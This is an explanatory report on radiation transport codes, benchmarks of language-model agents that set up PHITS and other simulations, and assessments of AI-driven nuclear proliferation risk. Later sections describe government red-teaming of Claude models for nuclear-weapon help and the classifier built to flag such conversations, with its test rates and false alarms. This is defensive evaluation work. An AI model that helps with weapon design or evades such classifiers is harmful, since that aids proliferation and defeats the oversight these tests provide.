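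$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{32}$$

of the possible combinations, or about 3%. A new problem could be within the tested range for four conditions and outside it for the fifth, and the user would have to know which of the five mattered. Often only one or two of them do, so the position is usually better than 3% suggests, but working out which ones takes knowledge of the physics.

Good engineers handle this by comparing their problem with the measurements the code has matched. If the problem is close to those measurements, they can estimate the likely error. Otherwise, they add a safety margin, do an experiment or find an independent way to estimate the answer. A hospital, for example, can check its shielding calculation with a radiation detector once the room is built. If no relevant measurement exists, the fact that many people are satisfied with the code on other problems doesn't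 show that it is accurate for this one.

User errors can also produce bad results from a code that suits the problem. Reactor analysts use the term "user effect" for the differences in results when several teams run the same code on the same case. *Toward AI-Agent-Driven Particle Transport Simulations* (Sato, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) lists the knowledge that a transport code requires: writing the input, modelling the shapes, defining the materials and source, choosing what to record, judging the statistical error and analysing the output. A code's developers can't make these choices for a problem they have never seen, but they can offer examples. The PHITS package includes lectures, sample inputs and recommended settings for common civil jobs, which make it safer to use on similar problems.

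Regulators don't accept the output of a well-known program by itself. The eCFR's *§ 194.23 Models and computer codes* requires applications concerning the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US underground store for nuclear waste, to describe the conceptual models and future scenarios behind the calculations. The store has to work for thousands of years, so nobody can wait for the measurements that would fully validate the prediction.

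### Should the codes be public?

Safety is the best argument for openness. A regulator who can run the same code as a reactor company, or preferably a different one, can catch errors that the company missed. ORNL reports that its centre manages more than 200 codes for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, partly so that the agency and the public can keep using them. Wide use exposes errors in the codes, and teaching them produces people who can staff hospitals and reactors. The Energy Department's nonproliferation office helps fund the centre, so at least some officials responsible for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons think distributing the codes is worthwhile.

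The United States also isn't the only supplier of transport codes. Finland's Serpent, Japan's PHITS and France's TRIPOLI-4 do similar civil calculations. Withdrawing the American codes would inconvenience many legitimate users, and a determined foreign government could get a code from another country or write its own.

The case for restriction starts with the fact that nobody can recall a program once people have copied it, whereas exporters can stop selling computers and old machines eventually break. A public solver saves years of work for a hospital, but also for anyone else with a use for it, and that saving matters most to a country with few specialists. Around 2000, when the MTOPS limits were failing, the Defense Science Board already preferred controlling software to controlling computers.

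Registration is a compromise that lets the Energy Department refuse some applicants and leaves a record that might help investigators later. But it relies on applicants to tell the truth about their plans, and a licence form is no better evidence of those plans than the computer logs Milhollin distrusted. The numbers of copies and customers don't show whether screening has ever stopped anyone who posed a serious threat.

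The case for openness is stronger than the case for restriction when it comes to general civil solvers, because the safety benefits are large and the programs have already spread too widely for new restrictions to do much. Restrictions make more sense for codes that a laboratory has never released, especially those that incorporate secret test results, because secrecy can still keep them from outsiders. They also make more sense for private help from an experienced user, which a country can't download and which Part 810 already treats as an export.

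## Language models begin to run physics codes, 2025 and 2026

More people can get public physics codes than know how to use them. A hospital physicist with a new shielding problem can get a good solver quickly, but may then need weeks to learn its input language unless a colleague already knows it. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether a language model can do some of that colleague's work.

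Many of the tests use an agent, which is a language model that can run programs and act on the results over many steps. A language model alone can only write an input file, but an agent can run the file, read the error message, change something and try again, which is also how most people learn a physics code.

The tests cover civil problems such as radiation shields, particle detectors and laser fusion. Newer models have surpassed most of those tested, so a score is hard to interpret without the model's name and a date.

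### Setting up the input

The most detailed results come from PHITSBench, which Ji and Boriskina, two mechanical engineers at MIT, published in July 2026. They drew its 282 tasks from the example library of the Monte Carlo code PHITS. In 65 tasks, the model receives a working input and a request to change it, for instance by raising the beam energy or swapping a material. In 131, it receives an input with a deliberate fault, along with PHITS's error message. In the other 86, it receives only an English description of the shapes, materials, radiation source and desired output, and must write the whole input.

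The researchers ran every input and compared its results with those of a reference run. For the 86 tasks that start from a description, the score is

$$S = 0.5E + 0.5F$$

where $E$ is 1 if the input runs without errors and produces all its output files, and 0 otherwise. $F$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the results match the reference in shape, total and position of the peak. A task counts as solved if $S$ is at least 0.95, so $F$ must be at least 0.9. An input that runs smoothly and gives completely wrong numbers scores 0.5 and fails. The other two groups of tasks put even more weight on the match.

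The model was a spring 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It solved these shares of the tasks:

| Task | No documentation | With the manual | With the manual and a catalogue of rules | As an agent, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a working input | 95% | 92% | 95% | Not tested |
| Repair a broken input | 70% | 84% | 89% | Not tested |
| Write an input from a description | 0% | 33% | 57% | 66% and 73% |

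GPT-5.4 could change a working PHITS input almost perfectly without any help. But without documentation it failed all 86 tasks that started from a description, usually because its inputs looked plausible but lacked keywords or had malformed geometry. PHITS is hard for a language model because its manuals and examples are not widely available on the web, so the model's training data probably included little of this material.

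Documentation made the largest difference. The catalogue holds the rules that the researchers had recovered from the PHITS source code. When Ji and Boriskina let GPT-5.4 reason for longer with the same documents, it solved only three more tasks. It seems to have lacked facts about PHITS more than reasoning ability. The two agents gained a further 9 to 16 percentage points by running the code and revising their inputs. Codex CLI, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, did better and cost about 82 cents a task. The researchers' own agent solved slightly fewer tasks and cost about 13 cents a task. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

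The 0% implies that a novice using GPT-5.4 without documentation would have failed at these tasks. The 57% required documentation, but anyone with a copy of PHITS has the manual, and an expert needs to write a catalogue only once for all later users. According to Sato and colleagues, the developers have included reference material and instructions written for AI agents with PHITS since September 2026. These provide some of the help that users used to get from an experienced colleague.

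Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, estimated how much time a coding agent can save in setting up a simulation. They used GEOS, a public code for simulating underground processes such as carbon dioxide storage in rock. An expert in the field who was new to GEOS took about three hours to write an input file. An agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reached the same quality in about five minutes, roughly 36 times faster, but the comparison covered only one person and one task. The researchers measured quality by how closely the file resembled a reference file, which is weak evidence of whether anyone would have understood the results.

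More than one company's models can do this. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026), which appeared in November, tested seven language models on a code that simulates the flow of loose grains. Each model attempted the same task three times with the same tools, and 20 of the 21 sessions finished it. No two sessions took the same course, even with the same model.

### Debugging

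PHITSBench's repair tasks suggest that language models are good at the easier part of debugging. Each broken input had one fault, such as a misspelled keyword or a missing value, and the model could read the resulting error message, which gave a clue to where the fault was. None of the 131 repair tasks involved an input that runs normally but returns a wrong number, which is where a beginner often needs more help.

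Agents can also introduce errors. The agent that Ji and Boriskina built failed 29 of the 86 description tasks. In four of these, GPT-5.4 had produced a correct input in a single attempt with the same documents. The agent failed those four because it changed parts that were already right while trying to deal with an unrelated warning.

Newer models have managed harder technical work. Sato and colleagues, who include the developers of PHITS, gave agents five tasks and ran each one ten times, using GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 from OpenAI, and Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Two of the tasks required the agent to add a routine to PHITS, compile the modified code and run it. One of these, an estimate of DNA damage from protons, also required a specialised library and a second program, and the developers write that only advanced users could previously have done it. The agents compiled and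 ran the modified code in all 20 attempts at these two tasks.

The developers helped the agents by telling them in the prompts which sample file to start from, and by rewriting the prompts after early versions led agents to simulate the wrong thing. A novice might not know what to put in the prompt. Still, compiling a modified physics code can stop a beginner for days, and these agents compiled the code every time.

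Results are weaker for a small model that anyone can download and run privately. Bamber and Wong (2026), in *Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model*, used Qwen3.6-27B, a model whose weights are public, on a single data-centre graphics processor. The task was to simulate a beam of electrons hitting a thin piece of silicon. This is about as simple as a detector simulation gets, and a grant for a ten-week summer internship supported the work. These were the outcomes of 50 runs:

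| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Results matched the reference | 21 |
| Results differed from the reference | 5 |
| Simulation ran, but the agent recorded no comparison | 4 |
| Agent ran out of room for text | 16 |
| Agent could not fix an error | 4 |

The success rate was 42%, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 56%. Most of the failures were technical. In 16 runs the model filled its context window, usually by looking up the same documentation repeatedly, and it often failed to retain the names of files it had made. Of the 26 runs that reached a comparison, 21 passed. In one of the five that failed, the simulated energies had the right average, and their spread was off by only about 2%.

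The 42% could be too high or too low as a guide to what such models can do. Bamber and Wong developed their tools on the test prompt, which may have inflated the score. The agent could also check its result against the reference and try again if the two didn't match, but a new calculation has no reference. On the other hand, Qwen3.6-27B is far from the strongest downloadable model, and larger models and better software tend to reduce the problem of running out of memory.

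### When the code runs and the answer is wrong

GPT-5.4 had 29 failures in PHITSBench when it had documentation and could run the code. Four were inputs that wouldn't run, and the other 25 ran without an error but gave the wrong physics. The most common cause, in 19 of the 29, was a badly specified output, in which the agent asked PHITS for the wrong particles, units, region or energy range. In one case the task called for a count of ionisations, but the agent's input returned a count of nuclear reactions.

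These are mistakes in deciding what to calculate, and a user might never notice them. Codex CLI's failures followed the same pattern.

Ji and Boriskina also gave Codex CLI four standard problems from outside the benchmark, and three of its answers were close to published data. It calculated that a proton beam delivers most of its energy in water at a depth of 15.65 centimetres, which should in theory be slightly less than the reference range of 15.77. It found that fast electrons travel 4.91 centimetres in water, against a published 4.90. In a simulated detector, it placed the energy peak of a caesium source at 0.661 million electronvolts, against a published 0.662.

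The fourth problem was how quickly lead weakens a narrow beam of gamma rays. The number of photons that get through a thickness $x$ without hitting anything is

$$N = N_0 e^{-\mu x}$$

where $N_0$ is the number that enter and $\mu$ is the attenuation coefficient, which is larger for materials that block the beam better. The agent obtained 1.07 per centimetre. The reference value is 1.25, so the agent was about 14% too low.

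The transport calculation was sound. Some photons that hit an atom in the lead carry on in a new direction with less energy instead of being absorbed. These should not count as part of the original beam, but the agent chose an output that included them, which made the lead look less effective than it is.

A 14% error in the coefficient grows with thickness. For five centimetres of lead, the agent's figure would overestimate the surviving beam by a factor of

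$$e^{(1.25 - 1.07) \times 5} = e^{0.9} \approx 2.5$$

and for ten centimetres by a factor of about six.

The simulation's random error was only about 0.1%. More computing would have reduced it further, but the answer would still have been 1.07.

Counting the scattered photons is sometimes correct. They also reach a person standing behind a lead wall, so a calculation of that person's dose would include them. Whether 1.07 was a good answer depends on what the user wanted to find out, which PHITS can't determine. The researchers caught the problem because photon absorption in lead is well known and they could look it up.

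### Do newer models still make these mistakes?

The tests by Sato and colleagues offer some evidence, because all five of their models are newer than GPT-5.4. The developers flagged 10 of the 50 answers as different from the rest for reasons they could identify. Two of these differences were harmless. One agent reported the outer radius of a shield instead of its thickness, and another got a slightly different count because of how its computer had compiled the program. In the other eight, or 16% of all the answers, the agent had set up something different from what the developers intended.

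One task was to find the thickness of polyethylene needed to bring the dose rate from a neutron source below a given limit. Eight of the ten runs gave 29 centimetres. The other two gave 26, because the agents left out the gamma rays that polyethylene emits when it captures neutrons. Another task was to calculate how often cosmic rays would trigger a detector in space. Eight runs gave between 23 and 27 counts a second, and two gave about 8. In those two, the agents had put the radiation source exactly on the boundary of an object, which can cause errors in PHITS. Both agents had access to the manual, but neither found its warning against this.

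All 50 runs finished normally, with no reported geometry errors and with the statistical precision the developers had requested. The agents' own checks therefore missed all the differences. The developers found them by comparing the ten runs with each other and reading the files.

The prompts were partly to blame. The shielding prompt specified the dose on the outside of the plastic without mentioning gamma rays. In a task that let the agent choose the shape of a simulated snowman, the ten answers ranged from 122 to 380 million electronvolts, and the developers accepted all of them because each was correct for the shape chosen. An experienced colleague would probably have asked what the user meant, but the agents made a choice and continued.

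Progress is hard to measure from these runs because the tasks differ from those in PHITSBench and the developers say they didn't design the runs to compare models. Sonnet 5 produced six of the ten flagged answers, but it did more runs than any other model, and both of the harmless differences were its own. The results show that models released after GPT-5.4 could still finish a calculation cleanly and get the wrong answer.

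Because most of the runs agreed, repeating the calculation would have exposed the odd answers here, but not a mistake that most of the runs shared. If eight of ten agents had left out the gamma rays, the two correct answers would have looked like the errors.

### The fusion benchmark from Los Alamos

A user also needs to understand the physics that a code represents. In October 2026, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the chip company NVIDIA published a test of this for inertial confinement fusion, *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 250 questions with answers, and two fusion researchers checked each pair. The questions required an explanation, a number, a derivation or the right equation. The team put them to 22 language models, three times each, without internet access.

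Three language models graded the answers without being told which model had written them. If at least two found a critical error, such as a wrong equation or wrong units, the answer could score no more than 40 out of 100, even if the final number was right.

| Model | Overall score | Score on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.2 | 58.9 |
| Inkling Small | 65.9 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 55.3 |
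| Nemotron Ultra | 58.3 | 48.5 |

Every model did worst on numerical questions. The judges found critical errors in 58% to 71% of numerical answers, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 scored 89 on questions about plasma equations but 58 on hydrodynamics and 55 on approaches to fusion.

GPT-5.4 was tested both here and in PHITSBench, but documents helped it only in PHITSBench. With the PHITS manual and catalogue, its success rate at writing inputs from scratch rose to 57%. When Radha and colleagues let it search the scientific literature, its fusion score rose from 63.2 to 64.5 at best, which could be chance. A smaller model, Gemma 4, improved from 35 to 49 with the same help. GPT-5.4 apparently already had most of the relevant information, and its remaining errors came from how it used that information.

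The laboratory also trained a model called Prospero on about 1.3 million scientific documents and a large set of worked questions. The training raised the model's score by 10.7 points to about 40, far below the best general-purpose models, and the model did worse than before on 53 of the 250 questions. In a field with a large public literature, the laboratory could have got better results by renting a bigger model than it did by training a mid-sized one.

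The benchmark has some weaknesses. GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra were both judges and contestants, although all three judges put the same models in the top three places. The researchers checked only 30 of the judges' decisions, and agreed with all of them. A question-and-answer test doesn't let a model run a simulation and learn from it. Sonnet 5 was not the strongest model available by then, so the scores probably understate what the best models could do in October 2026.

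### Who did what at Livermore

Livermore has gone further and let agents run one of its fusion codes. Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues first described the system in October 2025 in *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*. A user types a goal in ordinary English, and a group of agents runs simulations of a fuel capsule until the design improves. In the demonstration, the agents started with designs that failed to ignite in simulation and ended with ones that did.

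Livermore's staff had already done much of the designer's job. They had written and tested the physics code over many years, and they supplied the starting model of the capsule, the supercomputer, the limits within which the agents could change the design, and the criterion for ignition. They also restricted each agent to a short list of approved tools because they found this more reliable than letting the agents write their own programs.

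The agents changed the inputs, submitted and monitored the jobs, built a fast approximation of the code from the results, and looked at graphs to decide what to try next. These tasks are a tedious but real part of a designer's work. The agents did most of the setup and some of the interpretation, while people chose the problem and the equations.

Shachar and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional optimisation program would also have improved the design. They see the agents' advantage as flexibility, since a user can change the goal partway through or ask for an explanation. They also say that applying the method to real experiments would require calibrating the simulations against measurements and estimating their errors. Nobody built the capsule, so its ignition was only simulated.

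The system is good evidence that an expert with a trusted code can hand over routine work. It provides almost no evidence about what someone with neither the code nor the expertise could do, because the experts' choices had already removed most of the ways to go wrong.

### Is judgement the lasting limit?

Across these tests, the models did best at tasks where the computer reports mistakes, and worst at choosing what to calculate or noticing that an answer was wrong. Judgement may remain a human advantage, but that depends partly on how fast models are improving and whether they are getting better at judgement too.

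The evidence on the first point is strong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks a model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that this time is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for the best public models.

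The growth rate is more certain than the 27-hour estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62.

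METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and writing or repairing an input for a physics code is similar work. The best models of December 2026 would therefore probably score well above GPT-5.4's 73% on PHITSBench if given the same documents.

Judgement has improved less clearly. METR also tried some tasks without checkable answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason, according to the article, is that developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in coding and mathematics but difficult when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

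The research group Epoch AI found something similar when it tested models on its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which is a weakness if they have to check their own calculations.

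Even so, the scores are rising. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average of 65% for the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, a gain of 17 points if the two rounds are comparable, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%. Progress is too uneven to extrapolate, but the scores don't appear to have reached a fixed limit.

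Some recent successes also seem to require judgement. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Solving an open problem usually means choosing an approach that nobody has shown to work. This still differs from modelling a messy physical system, because other physicists can check a theoretical argument line by line.

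Many of the failures in the physics-code tests may reflect a lack of shallow tacit knowledge rather than of deep judgement. Ji and Boriskina traced many of the remaining errors to choices that experienced PHITS users make without thinking and seldom write down. Tests on civil problems with known answers can automatically catch a wrong unit or a forgotten particle, so models will probably learn to avoid such mistakes about as quickly as they have learned to code. As of December 2026, it would be unwise to claim that language models will always choose the wrong output.

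It is harder to decide whether to trust an answer that nobody has measured. A model can estimate the result in another way or check that it behaves sensibly in simple cases, and models may become better at this than most physicists. But the mistake in the lead example was found because the correct value was in a table. Without a table or an experiment, a more capable model has nothing extra to check its answer against, so validation remains a limit even if the model's judgement becomes excellent.

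None of these studies tested a novice. The people who wrote the prompts knew the physics, and those who checked the answers knew what to expect. The tests therefore show what the model can do with expert preparation, but they don't measure uplift. A novice might gain more than an expert, because the agent handles the steps that stop beginners, but would also be the least likely to question a figure of 1.07 with an error of 0.1%.

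## How governments, AI companies and analysts judge the nuclear risk, 2024 to 2026

Without a measurement of nuclear uplift, people judging the risk have had to rely on history, expert opinion and tests whose results are mostly secret. Their published conclusions seem to conflict. Allison and Herzog warn that AI could remove obstacles that have kept states from building weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, written for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Lackner and Kara (2025) treat the security of nuclear materials and facilities as the most urgent concern. They think AI developers can make significant progress on it without discussing how weapons work.

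Both can be right, because a government with its own enrichment plant doesn't need to steal material, and a terrorist group can't build such a plant. Other publications also differ in which actors they focus on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) came out of the same workshops as the Vienna paper. Stewart's *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (2024), written for the Middlebury Institute, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025), by Shaw, Williams and colleagues for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, draws on interviews with 32 experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 people in Washington in February 2026.

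| Publication | Who might cause harm | Part of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Allison and Herzog | States without nuclear weapons | Weapon design, production of material, concealment |
| Stewart | Anyone using a public language model | Help with producing CBRN weapons, including simulation |
| Lackner and Kara | Terrorists and criminals | Theft of material, sabotage of facilities |
| Frontier Model Forum | Terrorists and criminals | Theft of material, sabotage of facilities |
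| Shaw and colleagues | Mainly adversaries of nuclear-armed states | Attacks on nuclear forces, escalation, some proliferation |
| Federation of American Scientists | Nuclear-armed states themselves | Mainly command, warning and launch decisions |

Only Allison and Herzog, and Stewart, deal directly with the calculation gap. Shaw and colleagues list more proliferation and terrorism among their three main risks, but say their study does not examine whether AI helps weak actors acquire a weapon. People at the Washington meeting counted weapons research as one of eight ways nuclear-armed states might use AI, and thought it less risky than letting AI advise leaders in a crisis.

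### Could a model replace scarce specialists?

Allison and Herzog argue that a company won't build a specialised program for a nuclear task unless somebody wants to buy it. They say language models don't need such a buyer because companies train them to be good at mathematics, coding and science in general, which also gives them skill at nuclear problems.

Allison and Herzog discuss an objection by another political scientist, Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to bring new technologies into nuclear programmes. Earlier technologies were complex, needed tacit knowledge and often went to countries with weak institutions. They reply that general-purpose AI is already everywhere, so most states will have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, whose drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations.

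This is a good reply about adoption, but someone who knows how to use a language model may not know when its physics is wrong. A drone pilot finds out within minutes whether a technique works, whereas a designer who can't run a nuclear test might never find out.

Allison and Herzog also write that states can increasingly validate designs with simulations instead of the full-scale tests once needed. Their claim goes further than the evidence from the US weapons laboratories, which still calibrate their codes with old test results.

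To compare would-be proliferators with the inspectors and intelligence agencies looking for them, they define a Relative Advantage Index,

$$RAI(t) = P(t) - D(t)$$

where $P$ is a state's ability to evade detection at time $t$ and $D$ is everyone else's ability to detect it. They start $P$ at 20 and $D$ at 50, so the index begins at −30, in favour of the detectors. These numbers express the current consensus that detectors have the advantage, and nobody measured them. The authors call the index a heuristic and say it is not a forecast.

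A simple version shows how much depends on the assumed growth rate. If $D$ stays at 50 and $P$ doubles at a steady pace, the two are equal after

$$\log_2\left(\frac{50}{20}\right) \approx 1.3$$

doublings. That takes about 16 months if $P$ doubles every year, and more than six and a half years if it doubles every five. In the full model, $P$ follows an S-shaped curve, and $D$ rises in jumps, as it did after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991. The index is useful for showing what someone has to believe in order to be alarmed, but it can't show whether they are right.

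By their account, a weapon can be designed and assembled in small laboratories that are hard to observe, which is why monitoring concentrates on fissile material. Help with calculation would therefore speed up work that outsiders already have trouble seeing, but not the more visible work of producing the material. Allison and Herzog expect AI to help with that too. If they are right, that help would matter more, because material is the larger obstacle.

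Stewart's paper is from February 2024, when GPT-4 was a leading model. It lists five kinds of help that a language model might give:

- breaking a production process down into steps
- diagnosing technical problems
- writing code for design and simulation
- designing parts
- sending designs to a manufacturing service

Stewart thought the first of these would make little difference because books and websites already cover it. Stewart expected simulation to be one of the areas where models could help most, at first probably as an interface to existing software rather than a replacement for it. The 2026 tests on civil codes fit that prediction well.

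Stewart would ask whether each output adds anything to what is already online, and in particular whether the model can pass on tacit knowledge. The framework also covers whether stopping the output is proportionate, practical and perhaps required by law. Stewart notes that a company could breach export controls if its model gave technical assistance to a foreign user.

In the paper, Stewart called it "foolhardy" to rely on a language model for any critical task, because models made things up, lacked specialist knowledge and had not been trained to build simulations. But Stewart warned that these limits might disappear quickly, and by 2026 some of them had, at least on civil problems.

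### The case for guarding material first

Lackner and Kara think a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group. They accept that a group might make a crude device from public information, and conclude that the main obstacle is getting the material.

Their premise about public information is uncertain, since there is no public record of a small group trying. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. A model that explains public information adds little if that information is already enough. If it isn't, help from a model might matter, but the group would still need the material.

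The workshop experts thought AI would help attackers mostly by gathering and combining public information about facilities. Some doubted this was new, because older software can also sift through large amounts of data. The Forum therefore says AI may speed up existing threats more than create new ones.

Lackner and Kara want AI companies and the nuclear security community to share responsibility, but they expect most of it to fall on the people who protect nuclear sites. The companies don't know how each site is protected, and they can't put safeguards on models that other people run. The Forum similarly suggests that testing nuclear facilities' defences may be a better use of effort than testing models.

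The Forum funded the workshops, and this conclusion suits its members, but Lackner and Kara say their findings are their own. The division also makes practical sense, because a locked vault protects the material whichever model a thief consulted. Help with weapon design could still be harmful, but the workshops left that question out.

### What Anthropic and the US government tested

The US government has tested in secret whether commercial models could help someone develop nuclear weapons. In April 2024, experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to get it to give dangerous help. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and to include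 the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Firstpost reported at the time that Anthropic had disclosed no findings.

The main public result came in August 2025, when Anthropic described a classifier it had built with the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. The NNSA listed signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a security classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic.

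Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations with the NNSA, which couldn't tell Anthropic everything it knew. So Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. They repeated this process to improve the classifier.

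In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since all its errors were missed concerning prompts, the share of prompts that were concerning must have been about

$$\frac{1 - 0.962}{1 - 0.948} \approx 0.73$$

or nearly three-quarters. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300 prompts, which suggests that only 80 or so were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless prompts would still have about one chance in 20 of getting through 80 of them without a mistake. The prompts also came from the NNSA's own examples, so the test measured agreement with the NNSA more than performance on whatever real users might write.

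In real use, nearly all nuclear conversations are presumably harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose there are a million harmless conversations for every hundred concerning ones, and the classifier flags 95 of the concerning ones and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

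Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations in which people were only discussing events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. This result is better evidence than the artificial test, although the red team's prompts were deliberately alarming. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it can be hard to tell a legitimate researcher from someone trying to build a bomb.

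Anthropic's account omits the list of warning signs, the NNSA's prompts, and any finding about how much Claude could have helped someone develop a weapon. Anthropic says only that the NNSA had to keep "certain information" classified. The public therefore knows roughly how well a filter worked in one test, but not how dangerous the model would be without it. The government evidently thought the risk justified more than a year of expert time, but the NNSA may have found something worrying or may simply have been careful.

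### How company frameworks treat nuclear risk

The large AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. These frameworks often cover nuclear risk only as part of a combined category, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) argued that the company's protections met its own standard for CBRN capabilities as a group.

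Anthropic's main thresholds are now more specific, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a document on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic summarises its findings under four headings: two on chemical and biological weapons, one on AI systems that act against their users' wishes, and one on AI that automates research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, also opens its risk findings with chemical and biological weapons and gives no verdict on nuclear weapons there.

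The heading on automated research could in principle cover nuclear design, because it applies to AI that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below this threshold because the model had not doubled the pace of the company's AI progress and was not close to replacing its research staff. Those reasons are only indirect evidence about the model's ability in physics.

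Anthropic still addresses nuclear risk to some extent. California law requires leading AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the company says its framework covers radiological and nuclear threats.

Other companies classify nuclear risk differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 put nuclear and radiological risk in a category for further research, and limited its main thresholds to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers under one heading. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions may not reflect current policy.

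There is a reasonable case for giving nuclear weapons less attention than biological ones. The Frontier Model Forum points out that nuclear security has physical barriers and mature protections that biosecurity lacks. Some people at the Washington meeting complained that treating all weapons of mass destruction as interchangeable makes debate unproductive, and a single CBRN threshold makes this mistake more likely.

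Even so, one of Anthropic's tests for biology is close to the question that Allison and Herzog ask about nuclear weapons. Anthropic assesses whether a model could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one. It decided that Mythos 5.1 could not, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and a tendency to make mistakes that "require significant expertise to catch". The agents that ran civil physics codes had a similar weakness, which suggests a general limit of 2026 models. A state with good physicists of its own would still catch some of the errors.

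### Khlaaf's two objections

Some critics think the concern is premature. When Wired wrote about the nuclear classifier in 2025, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued that language models lack the sensitive data needed for weapons work and fail at basic mathematics.

The objection about mathematics no longer holds. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. Models still make many numerical errors when they work without tools, but agents can leave arithmetic to a program, and in the tests with physics codes the arithmetic was fine.

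The objection about data is stronger. Commercial models presumably haven't seen classified weapons data, and better reasoning can't supply measurements that aren't public, which is a serious limit for an advanced warhead.

Khlaaf's point matters less for a crude first device, because the three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had no classified data either. They had to learn from published physics and work out what to ask, and a language model might help with both. Khlaaf's point also doesn't apply to a state that has its own test data and wants help analysing it.

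The lack of data also makes a reassuring government test harder to interpret. If the NNSA's experts get nothing useful from a model, it might have good safeguards or it might lack the relevant knowledge. A later model could have more of that knowledge, so each new model needs a new test. The two models named in the 2024 pilot are now several generations old.

### Why nobody can easily measure uplift

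In principle, researchers could measure nuclear uplift as they have in biology, by comparing people who have an AI system with people who don't. But in a realistic nuclear study, whatever the participants worked out about weapon design would by law be Restricted Data, so they would need security clearances and their work would be secret.

In system cards from early 2025, OpenAI said that it had tested its models' nuclear knowledge without access to classified information, and that this limited which steps of weapons development it could assess. The Frontier Model Forum says testing for facility security risks has the same problem, because without details of real threats and weaknesses, a company can't design a good test or decide what score should cause concern.

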